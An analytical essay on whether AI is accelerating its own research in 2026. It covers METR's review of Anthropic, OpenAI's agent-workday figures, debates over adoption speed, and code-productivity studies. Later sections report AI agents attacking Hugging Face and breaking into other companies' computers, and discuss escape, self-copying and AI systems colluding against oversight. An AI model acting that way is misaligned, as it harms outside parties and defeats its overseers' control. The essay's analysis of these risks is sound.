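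OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had already said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*.

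The words "under human direction" are an important qualification in OpenAI's definition. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, counting only tasks whose outcome was clear enough for OpenAI's classifier to classify. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text OpenAI's agents produced, though a plan takes far fewer words than the code that implements it.

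By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the company would have 4.1 times as much research labour as its staff alone. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, with a fixed supply of experiments, research would then go 1.6 times as fast if labour had a third of the weight, and twice as fast if labour and experiments had equal weight. A day's work from an agent that needs frequent help is probably worth less than a person's, at least on the longer tasks.

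Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a great deal as well. It expects overall progress to lag behind figures like these, because its researchers will spend more and more of their time on the tasks AI does worst. Anthropic has met the same problem. Its engineers now merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and people cannot review it fast enough.

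Both companies describe research ability in the economic sense, since they report how much work AI does and, less directly, how much more their staff produce. Neither claims to have a system that can build a better successor by itself. Their evidence on productivity is also not very reliable. Anthropic thinks the fourfold gain reported in its survey of 130 employees was somewhat too high. METR had already questioned surveys of this kind in May, when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk assessments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI takes over all of it.

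### Why a steady rate is ambiguous

AI systems have improved at a nearly steady rate since 2024, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis puts the rise at about 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI has made research much faster, that rate should have increased.

The figures that Cunningham and colleagues used can roughly account for this without any acceleration. In those figures, each 2.7-fold gain in training compute or software efficiency adds 6.5 points. Training compute therefore adds about 9 points a year if it grows fourfold annually, and software efficiency adds about 7 if it grows threefold. The total of 16 is close to what Epoch measured.

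On these figures, better software accounts for less than half of the rise, so even a large change in the speed of research has a modest effect on the total. If software progress went 1.3 times as fast, the index would rise by about 18 points a year instead of 16, a difference that would be hard to notice when a few new models determine the trend. If software progress went twice as fast, the index would rise by about 23 points a year, an increase of less than 50%.

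AI could also be contributing even if progress is steady, because research gets harder. With returns to research of 1 and no duplicated effort, research effort has to triple every year for software efficiency to triple every year. If extra staff and chips only double research effort each year, AI has to increase it by a further factor of 1.5 to maintain that growth rate. If staff and chips triple the effort by themselves, efficiency grows at the same rate with no help from AI.

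The effects of automation also take time to appear. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so models released that September drew heavily on work led by people. OpenAI also limited some of its research during the summer, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, then restricted where its Astra model could run. The following week, it gave 59% less computing power to experiments with models of Astra's class, although most of the freed computing power went to experiments with other models.

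A public index covers only models that companies have released or let others test. If companies keep their best systems internal for longer, the public trend will understate how fast they are advancing.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic had promised to give outside evaluators access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. METR then spent several months investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's report appeared about six weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

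Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration.

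Anthropic had been more cautious in September, when it reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the technical report on Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The two results can be reconciled. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than a doubling.

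Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's safety policy as implying that the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025.

A doubled pace of overall progress would imply a larger speedup in software research. In the calculation for the public index, compute adds 9 points a year and software adds 7, for a total of 16. If compute still adds 9, software must add 23 for the total to double to 32, which is more than three times as much as before. This is still less than the factor of 5 that *AI 2027* gave to its superhuman coder. The calculation is rough because METR used Anthropic's internal capability index instead of the public one, and the balance between compute and software at Anthropic may be different.

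The estimate also depends on which models it includes. The public models alone gave a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and newer internal models raise it to about 1.9. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. Whether progress jumped once or sped up for good matters a great deal for the loop. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds an extra 15, progress is twice the old rate over the year that includes the jump, but only one and a half times the old rate over two years. A lasting change would keep it at twice the old rate.

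Runaway growth requires the pace to keep rising, so even a lasting doubling would not qualify. The later of the two periods METR compared had lasted only about a year. Mowshowitz finds the report's conclusions unsurprising, but in a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some forecasters are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the most likely outcome. He points out that small errors in estimating acceleration lead to very large errors in the predicted date.

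METR's evidence is still the most direct published on the question. Its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the result. But the study covers only one company, and Anthropic removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders have to take METR's word on bottlenecks, the issue that most divides the two camps. OpenAI has instead published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has improved over time. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI asked other companies to do the same so that people could compare the pace of progress.

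### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, reached a much more sceptical conclusion in September. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate also implies that the loop is too weak, but that it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger, if the two models measure strength in the same way. Naam says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

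Smith summarises Naam's three reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Naam expects that, because of diminishing returns, faster progress will need exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign that progress had accelerated. METR's report has weakened this last reason, at least for Anthropic, but not the other two.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support him on diminishing returns. In Smith's account, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, since returns to research could still be above 1.

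The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still expects a sudden change. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went in a few years from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He thinks both fields reward a system that persistently tries a huge number of ideas. The comparison fits the agents in Chen and colleagues' study well but fits those in the shadow evaluations badly, because they gave up on good ideas too early and could not use a proof to confirm that they had succeeded.

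Naam returned to the subject later in the autumn in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, with new data from OpenAI and Google. Forecasters often rely on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. According to Anthropic's June essay, this length doubles about every four months. The tasks behind METR's chart have clear outcomes that a program can score, and Naam argues that this makes them easier for AI than ordinary work. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

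This does not necessarily contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. That finding concerns scores on a capability index, while this one concerns messy work inside OpenAI, which had also restricted its newest model for part of that period. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same nominal length, which would hold down the measured success rate. Or AI may be improving quickly at tasks a program can score and slowly at everything else, as Cunningham and colleagues expect in the near term. Naam's data and the shadow evaluations both fit that last explanation. Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check whether its agents also got much better at long, messy research tasks while its index rose twice as fast.

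## Whether faster capability growth matters without wide adoption

If METR is right that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing twice as fast as before, this still won't affect a hospital or a law firm until people there adopt the new models and learn to use them well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. Slow adoption could delay the effects of existing capabilities. It could also slow capability growth, and with it the feedback loop, if AI systems can learn some skills only by doing real work in organisations.

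### Slow adoption as a limit on effects

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between a rise in AI capability and a change in society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives individuals, firms and governments many chances to shape the result. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, summarizes one as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Narayanan repeated the forecast that such change will take decades in a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

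Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is that people use AI much less than its fame suggests. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to Narayanan's World Bank slides. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also collected about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this mainly to safety, because complex models can fail in ways their makers did not foresee. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

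Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, argues that the evidence for slow adoption comes from the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it buys a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. Alexander, himself a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The owners of Grok, a chatbot on a major social network, showed little caution when they restored it soon after an untested update had led it to praise Hitler and describe violent crimes, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

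The guide answers that most tasks in a high-risk profession are mundane. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. That figure is hard to reconcile with Alexander's 76%, though the two surveys probably asked different doctors different questions. Both surveys also predate 2026's models, so neither is reliable evidence of how doctors use AI now.

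Alexander also replies that the adopters that matter in his group's scenario are the AI laboratories, governments and militaries. He notes that 51% of government employees in one survey used AI daily or several times a week, and that the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

The reply is strongest for the laboratories, which already use their newest models in their research. It is weaker for the military and the civil service. A large contract shows that a military intends to use AI, which is deployment at most under Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction. A civil servant who uses a chatbot every day may only be using it to edit emails. So Alexander has good reason to think that slow adoption elsewhere won't stop the loop, but he still has to explain how a very capable system inside one company would change the world outside it.

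In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate that the magazine Asterisk published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan ask about different dates. Narayanan asks when AI will have transformed the whole economy, which depends on the slowest adopters, such as medicine and law. Cotra asks when AI will first have explosive consequences anywhere. She is most concerned about harmful and illegitimate uses, because regulation and customers' preferences restrain them much less.

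Both dates could be right. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* explains that the first should be late because putting a powerful technology to use requires deep social and economic changes, and people fight over which changes to make and who gains from them. A company can start using AI to improve its own AI without winning any of those fights.

### Whether AI must learn from use

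Slow adoption would restrain the loop itself if some necessary knowledge could come only from use. Narayanan argues in his slides that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. When people adopt a product, its failures provide material for improving it, and the improved product attracts more people. He calls this a speed limit because the feedback can go no faster than people are willing to adopt the product. His example is again self-driving cars.

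In the debate, Narayanan adds that engineers won't always have to program the rare cases by hand. AI can learn them, though he thinks it will often have to do so inside real organisations. He also distinguishes the difficulty of collecting data from the harm mistakes can do. A reader can correct errors in an AI-written research report, whereas an agent that books travel may spend the customer's money on the wrong flight. He thinks this explains why report-writing tools became useful sooner.

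He illustrates the missing knowledge with a game of rock-paper-scissors. He lets a chatbot choose first, sees its choice, and wins every time. When he asked why he was so good at the game, one model answered that he must be reading robot minds. The answer missed that players are supposed to choose at the same time, which they can't do in a chat. He saw a marked improvement between versions of GPT-4 and assumes that OpenAI had trained the model to be more aware of its situation. If so, the example partly counts against him, because OpenAI would have supplied some of the missing knowledge in its laboratory. But GPT-4o, a later model, did worse.

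Alexander again answers that AI may come to need much less experience. In his group's models, data efficiency improves along with AI's other abilities.

Cotra describes how this might happen. AI companies could train a system on a huge number of video games and other tasks that are easy to simulate, and teach it to notice and correct its own errors. After ten million attempts at games, the system might need only 10,000 examples of long, realistic work, rather than ten million, to learn to do the job of a lawyer or an engineer.

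A system that can learn a job from fewer examples may not need wide adoption first. Suppose a large law firm completes 10,000 suitable cases a year. To learn the work within a year, a system that needed ten million examples would have to learn from a thousand such firms, so most of the legal profession would have to adopt it first. A system that needed only 10,000 could learn the work from a single firm in that time.

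Even in this example, the system still needs a year, because greater data efficiency doesn't make a lawsuit end sooner. In trials and policy experiments, it would reduce the burden on society by requiring fewer participants, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for the outcome.

If AI must learn by doing, slow adoption would limit AI research less than almost any other work. AI agents can do real research inside a laboratory and learn from their failures without any outside customer. Slow adoption elsewhere could still keep the resulting systems mediocre at running hospitals or negotiating contracts.

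### What Cotra and Narayanan would count as evidence

Both participants in the debate say what would change their minds. Narayanan doubts that a precise yes-or-no question could capture the claim that the outside world limits AI progress. He proposes instead that each side list the observations its view predicts, and that people then judge which list better matches what happens.

He would find it most convincing if an experiment developed a real-world ability entirely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples are driving, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent that could reliably plan weddings would impress him even if it were far too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He also said his assessment would change significantly if a general personal assistant that worked well without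 special preparation arrived in 2025 or 2026.

Cotra also asked Narayanan how he would react if outsiders could see inside AI companies and found staff deferring to AI across many kinds of decisions, with AI systems leading teams, handling purchases and moving large sums of money. He replied that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

Part of this has since happened. METR has looked inside Anthropic, and by the company's count Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research. But leading a task under supervision is much less than running a team or controlling a budget. Anthropic published its figures two months after Narayanan's July keynote, so the keynote doesn't show how he interprets them.

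Cotra mentions a difficulty with measures of this kind. One proposed measure is the share of software problems reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that AI solves instead of people. As AI learns to solve one type of problem, people give it every problem of that type, leaving only the ones it can't solve. The remaining problems could therefore look just as difficult for AI from year to year even as its abilities improved greatly.

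Tests of quick learning have a similar weakness, because outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data. Researchers have tried teaching a model a rare language from a phrasebook. This would be strong evidence of quick learning if the model became as fluent as it would from training on a large body of text. Cotra found the test unsatisfying because it didn't require fluency.

Cotra worries that AI companies will do just enough product work to keep investors interested and put the rest of their effort into AI that does research. A company might not bother to perfect a personal assistant now, for example, if it expected the job to become easy after an explosion in capability. The effects on everyone else would then arrive late and all at once. Narayanan agrees that some executives have openly described this strategy, but thinks it is unlikely to work because so much of the learning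 has to come from deployment.

Narayanan's confidence that effects will be gradual depends partly on his claim that AI has to learn from use. If he is right, companies must keep releasing imperfect systems, and the public will see weak versions of a danger before strong ones. If companies can instead train general skill on simulations and their own internal work, the first version the public sees could be very capable. Narayanan says he would support transparency rules that would show whether companies were doing this, and Cotra wants them too.

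### Physical limits on the gains from intelligence

More capable AI might have modest effects even if nothing limits its adoption. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model an economy in which everyone is free to use AI but physical inputs limit what it can achieve. Kording works on AI and Marinescu is an economist, and they wanted a model that could express the expectations of both fields.

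They divide production into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The intelligence sector covers any task someone could do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical even though they demand a lot of thought.

Kording and Marinescu combine the two sectors with the same constant-elasticity formula used for research labour and experiment compute. They take the elasticity from manufacturing, which makes the sectors complements, so growth in one sector adds less and less to output unless the other grows too.

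If the sectors start equal and have equal weight, and ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is again 5.7 times the original output, however much intelligence grows. If the physical sector has 70% of the weight, the ceiling falls to 2.4 times. If the sectors are substitutes instead, output has no ceiling.

Their main simulations track wages as AI takes over intelligence tasks and people move into physical work. In the baseline, wages first rise because the economy produces more, then fall because so many people are competing for the remaining jobs. When the stock of AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and then level off.

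Kording and Marinescu support the idea of saturation with three pieces of evidence. Computers and communications technology added at most one percentage point to annual economic growth at their peak, even though computing power was growing exponentially. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. Children chosen for a famous study for their very high IQs had respectable careers on the whole, but two boys who didn't qualify later won Nobel Prizes. The IQ evidence is the weakest, because differences among people are a poor guide to a system far outside the human range. The chatbot figure comes from early tools that answered questions and left all the work to the user.

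AI could still have enormous effects under a ceiling of this kind. An economy growing at 3% a year takes nearly 60 years to become 5.7 times as large. If AI brought it close to that ceiling within a decade, few people would call the result normal, even though growth had saturated as the model predicts. The ceiling also rises in proportion to the physical sector, so its height depends heavily on whether AI can speed up the building of machines, power stations and factories.

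Kording and Marinescu's model is little help in judging whether AI would speed up its own development, because they assume a rate of growth for AI instead of deriving one. AI capability could run away while the economy levelled off. They suggest that intelligence may bring better returns when people use it to improve intelligence. Research productivity has fallen in many fields, but they note that patents in computers and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s.

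### Code written and software released

Software development is the best place to look for a gap between capability and results, because programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a developer in the same calendar week one year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous twelve weeks.

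They followed three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of production | Output compared with similar developers before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
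| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company that measured only lines of code would conclude that its programmers had become 17 times as productive, although its customers received just 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with further work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes the two very poor substitutes. If the previous stage produces A times as much and the amount of further work stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

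[θ·A^(−3) + (1−θ)]^(−1/3)

Here θ measures how heavily a stage depends on the one before it. With θ at 0.5, a tenfold or even unlimited gain in the earlier stage raises the next by 26%. With θ at 0.9, an unlimited gain slightly more than doubles the next stage. Completely automating one stage therefore brings a limited gain unless AI also takes over the stages after it.

The same model predicts that a tool has more effect on the final product if it enters the chain at a later stage. The results fit this. Autocomplete, which only helps people write code, raised releases by 10%, while the three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. The gap between activity and output applies to tools up to the spring of 2026, and it would shrink if later agents could review code and prepare releases as well as they write code.

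Customers may be a further bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces they studied. But new apps did not attract more total use in their first three months than earlier ones had. The data don't show whether this is because many of the extra apps are poor or because people need longer to find and adopt good ones.

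The study did not randomly assign the tools, and a developer may adopt one just as a busy project begins. The matching should remove much of this bias. Release counts also don't measure quality, which the researchers could judge only from ratings and downloads.

The study's most important limitation for the loop is that it leaves out software that companies use only internally, such as an AI laboratory's research code. A laboratory uses this code itself, so it doesn't have to wait for the public to discover it. But it does have to review the code and run experiments, and Anthropic's engineers already produce more code than people can check. The 17-fold and 1.3-fold figures are a strong reason to distrust any estimate of faster AI research based on the amount of code AI writes, but they don't measure the gap inside a laboratory, where the final output is a better model.

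### Accidents and pauses in 2026

Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now* reports that systems OpenAI and Anthropic were testing in 2026 broke into other companies' computers. This harm did not require wide adoption of the systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme does not account well for these events. They had already accepted that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, but here no outside attacker was using the systems. They write in the guide that controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard, even if it does not share its makers' aims. The 2026 incidents are evidence against that, at least for the control methods two leading companies were using.

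The incidents also fit one of Narayanan's arguments. In the debate with Cotra, he said that people should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself, and that societies develop a kind of immune system if they meet weak versions of a threat first. The incidents were weak versions of this threat. Cotra had doubts about relying on this process, because defenders would need AI's help, and powerful systems with aims of their own might work together instead of keeping each other in check. In a series of lectures in autumn 2026, Paul Christiano treated the attack on Hugging Face as a warning of what more capable systems might do and argued for slowing down now (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

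The companies' response is also evidence about the loop. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and in September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The growth equations leave out decisions to stop, but people still control the chips, and a laboratory's managers can suspend its research whenever they choose. Chalmers thought such a decision was one way a self-amplifying process might fail to have its effect.

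A pause by one company delays its progress but doesn't weaken the feedback that drives it. The company also gives up more progress by pausing as research speeds up, so its incentive to keep going would be greatest when a pause might matter most. A company that stops for two weeks today gives up two weeks of progress at today's pace. If its research were going ten times as fast, the same pause would set it back by what now takes 20 weeks, and a rival could gain that much ground.

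The 2026 pauses did not last long either. By November, OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Astra equalled Anthropic's latest model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the pause had not left OpenAI far behind on that measure. Anthropic and Google had also released new models.

A longer pause would need either a law or an agreement among companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. President Trump called the industry's safety warnings a "hoax" and rejected new rules. In November, a member of Congress was still calling for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

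Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of such measures. They argue that governments could keep nuclear weapons from spreading only because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, and that AI has no equivalent, since the basic techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. This argument is stronger for an existing capability than for a runaway loop, which would need a very large stock of chips as well as known techniques. In the debate, Narayanan conceded that some kind of pause could be justified if a careful trial showed that AI already gave amateurs the means to cause mass harm, and if pausing would keep it from them. Until governments require a pause, a company will pause only for as long as its managers are willing to let rivals catch up.
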